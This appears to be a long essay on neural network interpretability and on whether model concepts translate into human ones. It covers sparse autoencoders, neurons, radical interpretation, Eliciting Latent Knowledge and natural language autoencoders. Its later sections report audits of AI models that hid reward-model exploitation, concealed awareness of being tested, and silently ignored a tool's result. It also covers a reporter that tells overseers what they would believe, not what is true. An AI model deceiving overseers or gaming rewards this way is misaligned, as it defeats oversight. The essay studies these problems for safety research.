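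The method can also miss variables that the network does use, because it assumes that the features add up to the activation. Suppose the direction for "large" is (1, 0), the direction for "grey" is (0, 1), and the activation for an elephant is (1, 1). One group of later neurons responds to "large" for every large animal. Another responds only to the combination of "large" and "grey", and supplies facts about elephants. The network then uses all three variables, but a dictionary that gave each its natural strength would reconstruct the elephant as (1, 0) + (0, 1) + (1, 1) = (2, 2), twice the actual activation. An autoencoder therefore has to leave something out, and what it leaves out depends on which description is sparser.

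One response to the objection is to train features to reproduce part of the network's computation. A transcoder, for example, learns to predict a later layer's output from an earlier layer's activations using sparse features, so its features must at least be useful for that prediction. Researchers can also test an ordinary autoencoder's features by changing them. The two "green" features described earlier passed such a test, since suppressing each one changed the model's answers in a different and predictable way. Features like these may therefore be the network's own, but finding one in a dictionary is not enough to establish that.

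### Does all computation run through features?

Some hopes for sparse autoencoders went beyond finding useful features. Paulo and Belrose trace them to the idea that researchers might list every feature in a model and then check, for example, that the model will never lie. This requires the strong assumption that everything a network does consists of features acting on other features, and that people can recognise what each feature means in isolation.

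The second part of the assumption is doubtful even for ordinary computer programs. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, a real variable with a simple function. But the counter doesn't represent anything in the program's input, so the inputs that make it equal 7 would probably have nothing in common. A network could contain variables like this, and the usual way of labelling features would make them look meaningless.

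The first part may fail too. Suppose a chess program rates one move above another after searching thousands of continuations. In some sense it "knows" that the move is better, but it need not contain a variable for the reason. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such knowledge tacit, meaning that a system behaves according to a rule without storing a statement of it. Some knowledge has to be tacit, because a system that could follow a rule only by consulting a stored version would need another rule for using that version, and so on without end.

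Finding a feature can also postpone an explanation. Learning that a model has an "Arabic text" feature doesn't tell us how the model recognises Arabic. It could use the alphabet alone, or the grammar as well. A big enough dictionary could even reconstruct every passage it was trained on perfectly by having a separate feature for each, without explaining how the model processes any of them.

These arguments show that a complete list of features might not be a complete explanation, but nobody has measured how much of a language model's computation is tacit. The arguments are compatible with the weaker claim that many concepts have their own directions.

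### Known concepts and unknown ones

A dictionary that has isolated a model's concept of a basketball player should make basketball players easier to detect, especially when there are few labelled examples. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. According to Peng and colleagues' summary, it compared probes trained on the features of a Gemma-2-9B autoencoder with probes trained on the model's raw activations. The features gave no advantage, even when the examples were few, unbalanced or partly mislabelled.

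AxBench, the benchmark in which prompting beat other ways of steering, also tested how well methods detect 500 concepts. Four simple methods, including an ordinary probe and asking a language model whether the concept was present, did better than the sparse autoencoder. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in response to findings like these.

Peng and colleagues think the results are weak evidence about what autoencoders are good for. The reconstruction is computed from the activation, so it can't contain more information than the activation does, and a probe with enough data gains nothing by using it. Also, in all the tasks where autoencoders failed, someone had already named the concept. Sparse autoencoders should be most useful when nobody knows which concept to look for, because probes and prompts can't produce a list of candidates.

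One example is a method for finding out what makes people click on news headlines. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, select the features that best predict clicks, and label them. The features included protests, "how to" questions and cats. Someone testing whether negative headlines get more clicks might not have thought of any of these.

This is a good defence of the method by the instrumental standard, and it fits how Anthropic's auditors used autoencoder features in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit, as candidates to test by steering. But it doesn't help the realist much. Researchers who want to learn about headlines don't need to know whether the features belong to the network or to the data, but a realist who wants to discover how the network itself works still has to check that it uses the features in the dictionary.

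### The return to neurons

In 2026, several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. They studied neurons in MLP layers. Each neuron computes one number, multiplies it by a fixed vector and adds the result to the residual stream. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that researchers can describe a model's computation as sparsely with these neurons as with autoencoder features.

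In October, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, who had helped to find some of the original evidence for superposition, argued that he and others had misread it. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports that retraining Inception v1 with modern improvements to its architecture made 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, when almost none had been before. The model's size and training data were the same, so a shortage of neurons can't explain why the original ones were hard to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions represented coarser concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than combinations of unrelated things.

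Cammarata also did preliminary audits of a language model, Qwen3-32B. He counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90 per cent of these halves have one main job. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. A neuron's history often explained an apparent mixture of jobs. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

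The companion paper is more systematic. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only a few of its many "expert" blocks. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' neuron activations, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the team tested in three ways:

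- Another model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, and was right 95 per cent of the time.
- The team switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values guessed from the description. This undid 73 per cent of the damage that could be undone.
- A model used the description to write new text, which activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

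The second and third results are better evidence than a label score because they test how the neuron affects the model and whether the description works on text nobody had collected.

Two weeks later, Shone and Dunlap (2026) published related work from Anthropic's fellowship programme, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron that contributed unrelated concepts at different times would not be counted. They also found that making a model forget a fact usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

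Neurons are also useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons chosen by their descriptions steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons chosen this way detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Critics replied within weeks. The sparsity result came from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9 per cent rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the largest model in that family still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, so following its whole computation would mean examining far more neurons.

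The new results also leave open the possibility of superposition in some parts of the network. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that something like it probably occurs in the residual stream, where more compression is needed, but not in MLP neurons, where the overlap would cause too much noise.

### Are neurons the network's own concepts?

Neurons have an advantage over autoencoder features that matters to a realist, because the network itself fixes the axes and no sparsity penalty is needed to justify treating neurons as distinct. If two neurons receive the values (1, −1) and set negative values to zero, the result is (1, 0). Rotating the values by 45 degrees first, as in the audio example, gives (1.41, 0), which has no negative value to remove, so rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Setting negative values to zero is therefore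 a different computation on the rotated axes. The neurons of current language models use smoother functions, but these also act on each neuron separately.

So the network computes with its neurons, but each neuron is not necessarily a variable in the algorithm the network runs. In the hand-built matching network described earlier, "the inputs match" corresponds to both neurons being zero, not to either neuron alone. Shone and Dunlap found that facts are spread over many neurons, which suggests that language models have similar structures involving more neurons.

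The labels still depend on human choices. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the word "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron has two unrelated jobs if we judge it by its inputs, but only one if we judge it by its output. Cammarata acknowledges that his percentages depend on what counts as "one thing", and thinks this matters little. That may be right for someone who wants to predict what the neuron will do. But someone asking which concept the network has needs to know what counts as one thing, and the neuron's activations don't determine that.

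Tigges and colleagues judge a description of a neuron by how well it can be used to predict, simulate and activate that neuron. This applies the instrumental standard to the network's own units. Telling passages that activate a neuron from random text is also a fairly easy test. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) writes that one original purpose of this research was to anticipate behaviour nobody had yet seen, including in situations unlike the training data. A description that works on ordinary text could fail in those situations, just as the label "fish" fails for a variable that responds to fingers.

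Even so, it is striking that short English descriptions predict the activity of so many neurons this well, when nothing in training rewarded neurons that people could describe. One possible reason is that these models learned from text people wrote.

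## Does training on human text make a model's concepts translatable into ours?

The idea that learning from human text makes a model's neurons easier to describe in English depends on a more general argument:

1. The model predicts human text well.
2. What people write depends on the distinctions they draw, such as the one between a threat and a joke, so a model can predict their text well only if it tracks those distinctions.
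3. A model that tracks a distinction has an internal variable for it.
4. The model's internal variables therefore match our words.

If the argument works, researchers can label a model's variables in English without worrying much that the model's concepts are alien to us.

The conclusion, though, could mean either that our words have counterparts among the model's variables or that the model's variables have counterparts among our words. The first can be true without the second, just as every entry in a tourist phrasebook has a Finnish translation but most Finnish words are not in the phrasebook. The premises support at best the first reading, but someone who wants to know everything a model is computing needs the second.

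Philosophers studied a similar problem, known as radical interpretation, long before language models existed. They asked how anyone could work out what a speaker means and believes without a shared language or a dictionary.

### Quine's rabbit

Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, imagines a linguist who meets a speaker of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess and tests it by asking "Gavagai?" in other situations. If the same sights prompt the speaker to agree to "Gavagai?" and the linguist to agree to "Rabbit?", the two sentences have what Quine calls the same stimulus meaning.

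This doesn't settle what the word "gavagai" refers to. Whenever a rabbit is present, so are its attached parts, so "attached rabbit part" fits the same evidence. The linguist could point to the rabbit's ear and then its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. But a "yes" counts against "attached rabbit part" only if the linguist has translated "the same as" correctly. If the speaker's phrase means "part of the same rabbit as", the speaker would also say yes. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, philosophers still disagree about whether Quine can always keep the rival translation in this way.

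Quine concluded that there is no right translation, not just that the linguist can't find it. He thought that the physical facts determine everything there is to determine, and that they don't determine which translation is right. Bostrom (1995), in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, considers the known arguments on both sides unsuccessful and suspects that the degree of indeterminacy is not very high.

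Quine's claim is that more evidence would not settle whether "gavagai" refers to rabbits or to attached rabbit parts, since no photograph could separate the two. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, compares "gavagai" to an image classifier that has seen wolves only in snow and attaches the label "wolf" to the snow. The classifier's case is easy to confuse with Quine's, but it is an ordinary shortage of evidence, because a photograph of a wolf on grass would show what the classifier responds to.

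Quine also chose not to look inside the speaker's head, which he said "would be inappropriate even if feasible". He wanted to study the usage that a community teaches its members, not the wiring that produces it in one person. Training already ensures that a language model uses words roughly as we do, and interpretability researchers want to understand the wiring that produces this usage.

### Davidson, Lewis and the principle of charity

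The philosopher Donald Davidson allowed the interpreter slightly more evidence, namely which sentences the speaker holds true and when. The interpreter still has to work out both what the sentences mean and what the speaker believes, since both affect which sentences the speaker holds true. Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, by which the interpreter chooses the reading that makes the speaker as rational and intelligible as possible. If someone says "Es regnet" whenever it rains nearby, the interpreter assumes that the speaker has noticed the rain, and concludes that the sentence means "It is raining".

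The principle of charity sometimes allows more than one interpretation. Suppose a woman calls emeralds "blue". She may mean green by "blue" and be right about emeralds, or mean blue and be wrong about them. Davidson thought an interpreter could choose either option and stick to it. He also pointed out that we could take "Rome" to refer to an area 100 miles south of Rome if we also take "is a city in Italy" to be true of areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. "Rome is a city in Italy" would still be true. Davidson considered this harmless, like having more than one temperature scale.

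An interpreter who applies the principle of charity assumes from the start that a language model thinks much as we do. The resulting interpretation will make the model's concepts look translatable into ours, so it can't be evidence that they are.

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, let the interpreter use far more evidence. He started with all the physical facts about a man, Karl, including what happens inside his body and everything that has happened to him, and asked how these facts determine Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. A solution has to satisfy six constraints, including that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, and that the rules of his language should be finite and reasonably simple.

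Lewis's version of charity also takes account of Karl's history, so we should attribute to him the beliefs we would have formed from his evidence, including the mistakes we would have made. This version is less reassuring about language models, because a model trained only on text has read a great deal about rain but has no other evidence of it. A charitable interpreter should therefore expect many of its beliefs to be about what people write.

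Lewis accepted that some details of Karl's grammar might be indeterminate, and that an imperfect fit could allow different compromises. But he refused to accept that two different sets of beliefs and desires could both satisfy every constraint perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he wrote, this would show that "we have not yet found all the constraints". He called this a credo, and it is more a statement of confidence than an argument.

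According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later added the constraint that, among the interpretations that fit, we should prefer the one in which words refer to the most natural things and properties. "Green" then means green, and not "green until a certain date and blue afterwards", although both fit everything a speaker has said so far. If the world has such natural groupings, a person and a neural network might both learn them, which would support the translation argument without relying on charity.

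### From Karl to a neural network

Lewis's problem was imaginary because nobody knows all the physical facts about a person. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the corresponding task for a neural network is much more realistic, because researchers can record its weights, activations and training history, and run it under any conditions they like. In computational interpretation, as Chalmers calls this task, researchers use these facts and relevant facts about the environment to work out what the system believes and wants.

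Chalmers argues that a list of active concepts would not be enough. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition could be a goal, a belief or something the model is only supposing. He therefore proposes "thought logging", a system that would list a model's most important attitudes as they change. A chess program's log might include the goal of winning and a judgement, with 80 per cent confidence, that a certain queen move will win. He expects progress on this to take decades.

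To write such a log, researchers need to know what gives an internal state its content. According to Chalmers, existing theories mainly appeal to the information a state carries and how the system uses that state. Harding's first two conditions are based on the same ideas. Chalmers thinks neither is enough alone. Information explains content well in perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Use works better for those concepts, but often doesn't settle which of several possible contents a state has. So even complete knowledge of a network's computation would not give us a translation without a better theory of content, which may or may not be possible.

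Content may also depend on things outside the network. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. The people there call it "water", but the word refers to that other liquid. Chalmers mentions the view that language models inherit the meanings of their words from the language they learned. On that view, "water" in a model's output would mean water, which would help us translate what the model writes but not its internal variables, because those are not words in any public language.

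Chalmers leaves open whether a language model's attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world, but he thinks models can represent at least the structure of the world beyond language.

### Do separately trained networks learn the same groupings?

The best-known evidence for shared natural groupings is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Under this hypothesis, the representations of different networks converge on a common model of reality as the networks get larger and train on more data, even if one network learns from text and another from images.

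Huh and colleagues tested this with 1,024 pictures and their captions. For each picture, they listed the ten others that an image model represented most similarly. They did the same for each caption with a language model, then counted how many of the listed captions belonged to the listed pictures. The overlap was larger for more capable language models.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that the overlap reflects only coarse similarities. With the original 1,024 pairs, one typical combination of models scored 0.135, meaning they shared between one and two of the ten neighbours on average. Chance would give about 0.01. When the researchers searched for neighbours among 15 million pairs, the score fell to 0.008, or fewer than one shared neighbour in a hundred, though this is still far above chance for a pool that size.

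In a small collection, the only close matches for a picture of a car may be a few other cars, so both models choose them. In a large one, the image model can find a car seen from the same angle, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow with the collection, agreement stayed stable. They conclude that the models share broad categories but organise the examples within each category differently. They also found that the link between agreement and language ability levels off for recent models.

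Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some similarity measures give higher scores to networks with longer activation vectors, even when the vectors are random. Deeper networks also get higher scores, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers and deeper networks have more pairs. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and measured how far the real scores exceeded the scores with shuffled captions.

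Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of language and image models. One standard measure of overall geometry had a correlation of 0.86 with language ability before the correction and 0.45 after. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them. Koepke and colleagues reply that with only 1,024 items, even the nearest neighbours reflect little more than broad categories.

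*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), by contrast, calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but it also notes that in the original study, similarity rose clearly with model ability only when measured by neighbour overlap.

Text models seem to resemble each other more closely. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied models that turn a whole text into one vector, called an embedding. They trained a translator between two such models without showing it both models' embeddings of the same text. They trained it to produce vectors indistinguishable from the second model's real ones, and to recover the originals when translating back. In the best cases, the similarity between translated and true vectors reached 0.92, where 1 means the same direction, and the translator matched more than 8,000 shuffled embeddings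 to their counterparts without a mistake.

This is striking because it resembles radical translation without any shared objects to point at. It works because the embeddings form a lopsided cloud, so only one way of laying one cloud over the other fits well. It could fail if the cloud were symmetrical. In the earlier audio example, if clips of speech alone and music alone were equally common, a translator could map speech to music without producing an error signal.

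But even perfect agreement between models would not identify their variables. The two audio networks have the same neighbours and distances, but only one has a coordinate for speech. These studies also mostly compare networks with other networks, not with people. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that without a criterion for what fixes the content of an internal state, researchers may mistake a chance correlation for a shared representation.

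I think these results support a modest version of the translation argument. Networks trained on human data probably distinguish many of the broad categories we do. The evidence that they share our finer distinctions, such as the one between lying and joking, is much weaker.

### A theorem about shared variables

Two systems can make identical predictions and still have different hidden variables. Consider two models of a pair of fair coin tosses. One treats the tosses as independent and has no hidden variables. The other sets at random whether the tosses will match, then sets the first toss at random, and computes the second from these. Both models give each of the four outcomes a probability of one quarter, but only the latter has a variable for whether the tosses match.

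Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when this can't happen. They consider two agents who make the same predictions about some data but may explain the data with different hidden variables. Divide the data into two parts, X₁ and X₂. Let A be one agent's variable and M the other's. The theorem has two conditions:

- Given M, the two parts are independent, so that M accounts for everything that links them.
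- A can be worked out from either part alone, so that A = f(X₁) = g(X₂).

If both hold, A is a function of M, so anyone who knows M can work out A.

The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. For any fixed value of M, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f(X₁) and g(X₂) are independent too. Both equal A, so they always equal each other. Two independent variables can always be equal only if neither varies, so A has just one value for each value of M. Wentworth and Lorell also proved a version for when the conditions hold only approximately.

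For example, suppose a factory makes some coins that land heads 90 per cent of the time and others that land heads 10 per cent of the time. If someone tosses one of these coins 200 times, either half of the tosses almost certainly reveals the coin's type, so any set of variables that fully explains why the halves resemble each other must contain that type. Whether two tosses match fails this test, because one toss alone doesn't reveal whether it matches the other.

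Some concepts in text are like the coin's type. For example, a reader can tell from either half of a long article that it is about chess. If a model's variables account for everything the halves have in common, the topic must be recoverable from them. This is probably the best theoretical support for the translation argument, because it gives a reason for different minds to share concepts and specifies which ones they would share.

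The theorem applies only to concepts that can be worked out from each half of the text separately. Whether a particular sentence is sincere may not qualify, because it may depend on a single remark. The agents must also make the same predictions, and language models don't predict text exactly as people do. M can also be everything the network has computed about the text. The theorem then guarantees only that the concept can be recovered from all of this together, possibly by a very complicated function. It doesn't guarantee that any single feature carries the concept or that later layers use it. Matching individual variables requires stronger conditions, under which each agent's variable can be worked out from the other's.

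### Fluent use is weak evidence

A language model can discuss rabbits for hours without saying anything odd about them. It is tempting to treat this as evidence that the model has our concept of a rabbit. How strong the evidence is depends on how likely the fluency would be if the model didn't have the concept:

odds after seeing fluency = odds before × P(fluent | our concept) / P(fluent | other variables)

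Training adjusts the network until it predicts human text well, whatever variables it uses to do so. If variables unlike our concepts could also have produced fluent text, then fluency is very likely whether or not the model uses our concepts, so it barely changes the odds that the model does. Fluency would be more surprising in a system that had not been selected for it.

Fluency can be stronger evidence that a model uses concepts like ours when the text is unlike anything in training. A model that relied on shallow patterns would be more likely to fail on a question about a rabbit's shadow on the moon than on one about carrots. But an unfamiliar question only rules out variables that would have produced a different answer. The earlier image model that recognised fish by anglers' fingers would have passed any number of new tests on photographs of anglers.

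The premise that a model needs a variable for every distinction it tracks is also doubtful, because some of what a model knows may be tacit. For example, a model might treat threats and jokes differently because of dozens of small differences in how it handles particular phrases, none of which is a variable for "threat".

### What people would say and what is true

A variable may match one of our words on almost every input and still have the wrong content. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an especially troublesome case, in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A second component, the reporter, reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Developers train the reporter on cases where people know the right answer.

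Two different reporters would do well in this training. The direct translator translates what the system represents about the diamond into English. The human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. They give the same answers as long as the person is right. If a thief steals the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator reports that it is still there.

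Developers could try to favour the direct translator by rewarding simpler or faster reporters. Christiano and colleagues point out that this could backfire, because translating the system's concepts may take more computation than imitating a person if those concepts are very different from ours. This approach therefore works best if the system's concepts are already close to ours, which the translation argument was supposed to establish.

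Training on human text makes the problem worse in one respect, because it directly rewards a model for predicting what people will say. For the myth that people use only 10 per cent of their brains, a variable for "true" should be low, but a variable for "people often say this" should be high. As with the truth probes described earlier, tests on uncontroversial facts can't tell the two variables apart.

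Researchers can use common myths to tell a variable that tracks the truth from one that tracks popular opinion, because the two differ and researchers know the truth. This doesn't help with questions that everyone gets wrong or nobody can answer, which are the questions where a direct translator would be most valuable. A network that learns to describe activations in English, the subject of the next section, could have the same flaw.

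### Concepts without words

Even if our words have counterparts in a model, the model may also have useful concepts that we have no words for.

The clearest example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that became stronger at chess than any human player by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for directions in its activations that distinguished the plans it chose from weaker ones it had considered. They kept those that helped another network choose better moves and were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

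They then tried to teach these concepts to four grandmasters. Each player attempted some chess positions, studied AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated the same concept, and then attempted new positions. All four did better afterwards. The sample was small and some of the improvement may have come from practice, but the result suggests that people can learn a concept from examples even when nobody has a word for it.

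AlphaZero is not a direct counterexample to the translation argument, because it never trained on human text. But human text contains patterns that its writers never noticed. People publish chess games, gene sequences and tables of measurements without understanding everything in them. A model that predicts such material well may need distinctions that nobody has drawn. Even ordinary prose may reveal facts about its authors, such as where they grew up, through habits that neither they nor their readers could name.

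Lewis described Karl's beliefs using sentences of our language or Karl's, but Chalmers thinks a thought log may need new notation for propositions that neither language can express.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing new words. They trained an embedding for one new word, without changing the model, so that people could use the word in a prompt to control the length of the model's answers. Another new word made the answers more varied. But as with steering vectors, a word that controls behaviour doesn't necessarily name a variable that the model normally uses. People would also have to learn what such a word means from examples, as the grandmasters did.

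So we may still be able to learn a concept that we can't translate. This is good news for interpretability in general, but it undermines the usual practice of giving every feature a short English label. If a feature has no good English equivalent, a language model asked to label it will normally give the nearest phrase, and readers won't know how much that phrase leaves out.

### Is there a further fact to find?

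An interpretationist would say much of this worry is misplaced. Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if we can usefully predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent that has them. If two sets of beliefs predict the behaviour equally well, he thought there need be no further fact about which set it really has. On this view, someone who has found the most predictive interpretation of a model has nothing left to discover about what it believes.

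Dennett's reply is reasonable for rabbits and rabbit parts, but it doesn't make the human simulator harmless. It applies only when two interpretations predict everything the system would do equally well, including in untried situations. The human simulator and the direct translator agree in training but give opposite answers once the thief has put up the photograph, so even an interpretationist should want to know which one a developer has built.

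Looking inside a network can settle some questions that Davidson left to the interpreter's choice. Suppose a language model calls emeralds "blue". Researchers could check whether its internal state for the colour of emeralds resembles its state for the colour of grass or of the sky. They could then copy that state into a prompt that asks for something of the same colour. If the model answers "grass", it probably represents emeralds as green and uses the wrong word for their colour. If it answers "the sky", it probably has a false belief about emeralds. Davidson's interpreter had only the woman's sentences and circumstances to go on.

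No experiment of this kind will rule out an interpretation on which "Rome" refers to an area 100 miles south of Rome. If researchers shift the reference of every place name and adjust the predicates to match, the weights, the activations and the results of every intervention stay the same. Lewis would reject the shifted interpretation as less natural, while Davidson would say that both interpretations describe the same facts on different scales. Someone relying on the interpretation can ignore this dispute, because both give the same predictions.

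Internal access therefore removes some indeterminacy, and much of what remains is harmless. The practical danger is a label that has passed every test so far but would fail in a new situation. Researchers can find such a failure only if they think of a rival label and a case that would distinguish the two, which is hardest when the right label is a concept they don't have.

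## Can a trained translator tell us what an activation means?

A radical interpreter has to translate personally, whereas AI researchers have, since at least 2024, trained language models to translate another model's activations into English. Unlike a list of active features, a sentence can express a whole proposition. But a language model will write fluent sentences whatever the activation contains, so how far to trust them depends on what the translator's training rewarded.

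### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to take activations as input and answer questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested one on a model trained to play a version of Taboo, in which the model had to lead the user to a secret word without writing it. The oracle named both the goal of the game and the secret word, "tree", from the model's activations.

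According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the standard training data combine questions about conversations, yes-or-no classification tasks, and web text for which the oracle predicts the words before or after the activations. Training optimises the oracle to match answers that researchers already know, usually because they have the text. Users then infer that the oracle's answers to new questions, such as whether a model has a hidden goal, also come from the activations.

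A trained translator's answers may not tell us what an activation means, because the translator could work out what the text said and answer from that, or answer from its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested both possibilities with questions on six kinds of fact, such as which currency a country uses. A Llama model trained to read activations scored 0.64 on average, and so did a Llama model that saw only the text. The team also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and answers based on the reconstructed text were about as accurate on most of the tasks. When the translator and the model it was reading knew different things, the translator's answers often reflected its own knowledge.

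The forum post *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes the same problem with Chinese models that lie about politically sensitive topics. The oracle was a fine-tuned version of Qwen, which already encodes the censored facts, and it answered more readily when it received no activations. It also scored only 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, at predicting whether a model was about to answer A or B. But it predicted neighbouring words in a model's reasoning better than an ordinary language model did, so it was getting some information from the activations.

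### How a natural language autoencoder works

A question also gives an oracle a cue to build a plausible answer around. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that needs no questions. It uses three copies of the model under study:

- The target model stays unchanged and supplies the activations.
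- The verbaliser receives one activation, in place of a word in a fixed prompt, and writes a description of four or five short passages.
- The reconstructor sees only the description and outputs a vector. It consists of the model's layers up to the one the activation came from, plus a final linear step.

If h is the activation, z the description and R(z) the reconstructor's output, training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the copy:

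L = E[‖h − R(z)‖²]

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a reconstructor that always outputs the average activation.

Training can't start from plain copies of the model, because a verbaliser that has never been given an activation in place of a word writes nonsense. The team therefore gave Claude Opus 4.5 passages of text and asked what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learned to write Claude's summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. After this warm start alone, the reconstructions explained about 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations.

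In the main phase, which uses no summaries, the verbaliser writes descriptions, and reinforcement learning makes those that lead to accurate reconstructions more likely. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions. A penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting far from its initial style. The finished autoencoders for three Claude models explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations.

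Training therefore optimises reconstruction, but people want to infer that the description is true, including any part about what the model plans or suspects.

### Evaluations and audits

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first tested the descriptions in five settings where they could anticipate what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only a little. On one set of classification questions, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 per cent. The researchers note that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all of these tests, so the tests are mainly useful for comparing one autoencoder with another.

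The audit of Opus 4.6 before its release offers more interesting evidence. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The descriptions of the model's activations referred to Russian even before the word "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the auditors changed the drink to champagne. The auditors suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English with untranslated replies, and later found such data.

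In another case, the auditors asked the model to use a tool for a sum whose answer is 491, and rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had calculated the answer in advance and relied on that result. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much features inside a network contribute to an output, supported this account. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the model called the tool, and it contributed more to the answer than a feature for the tool's result.

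The researchers also used the descriptions to look for evaluation awareness that the model did not express. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as showing awareness if any of the descriptions referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates of 26 per cent on a popular coding benchmark, 16 per cent on a test of destructive actions and under 1 per cent in ordinary conversations. The rate fell when the team made prompts more realistic. It also rose when they steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away.

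These results show that the descriptions track something that differs between tests and real use. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that this something need not be a belief about being tested. A state that responded to artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would produce the same pattern in all three comparisons. The measure also misses cases. In a scenario that tempted the model to commit blackmail, it detected less awareness of being tested than the model had openly expressed in writing.

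The automated auditing benchmark has a known answer because researchers trained its target, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, to exploit supposed flaws in the reward models that score chatbots' replies, and to hide that it was doing so. For example, the target puts chocolate in recipes. An AI agent succeeds if it discovers that the target is knowingly exploiting such flaws. Without access to the training data, agents with an autoencoder succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent for agents with other tools.

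That is a low success rate but a real improvement, and the autoencoder's training text did not mention the fictional study that had taught the target about the flaws. However, the text produced by autoencoders for a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the reward models. The tool also did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found.

### What the round trip rewards

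Suppose a verbaliser writes "mouse" wherever it would have written "rabbit", and vice versa, and the reconstructor swaps the words back before reading. If π is the swap, the new reconstructor is R′(z) = R(π⁻¹(z)), so R′(π(z)) = R(z). The reconstruction error is unchanged for every activation, although every description that mentions either animal is now wrong. The rotated audio code has the same problem, with rotated axes instead of swapped words. Because reconstruction error doesn't favour ordinary English, the warm start and the penalty for drifting from it have to keep the descriptions in ordinary English.

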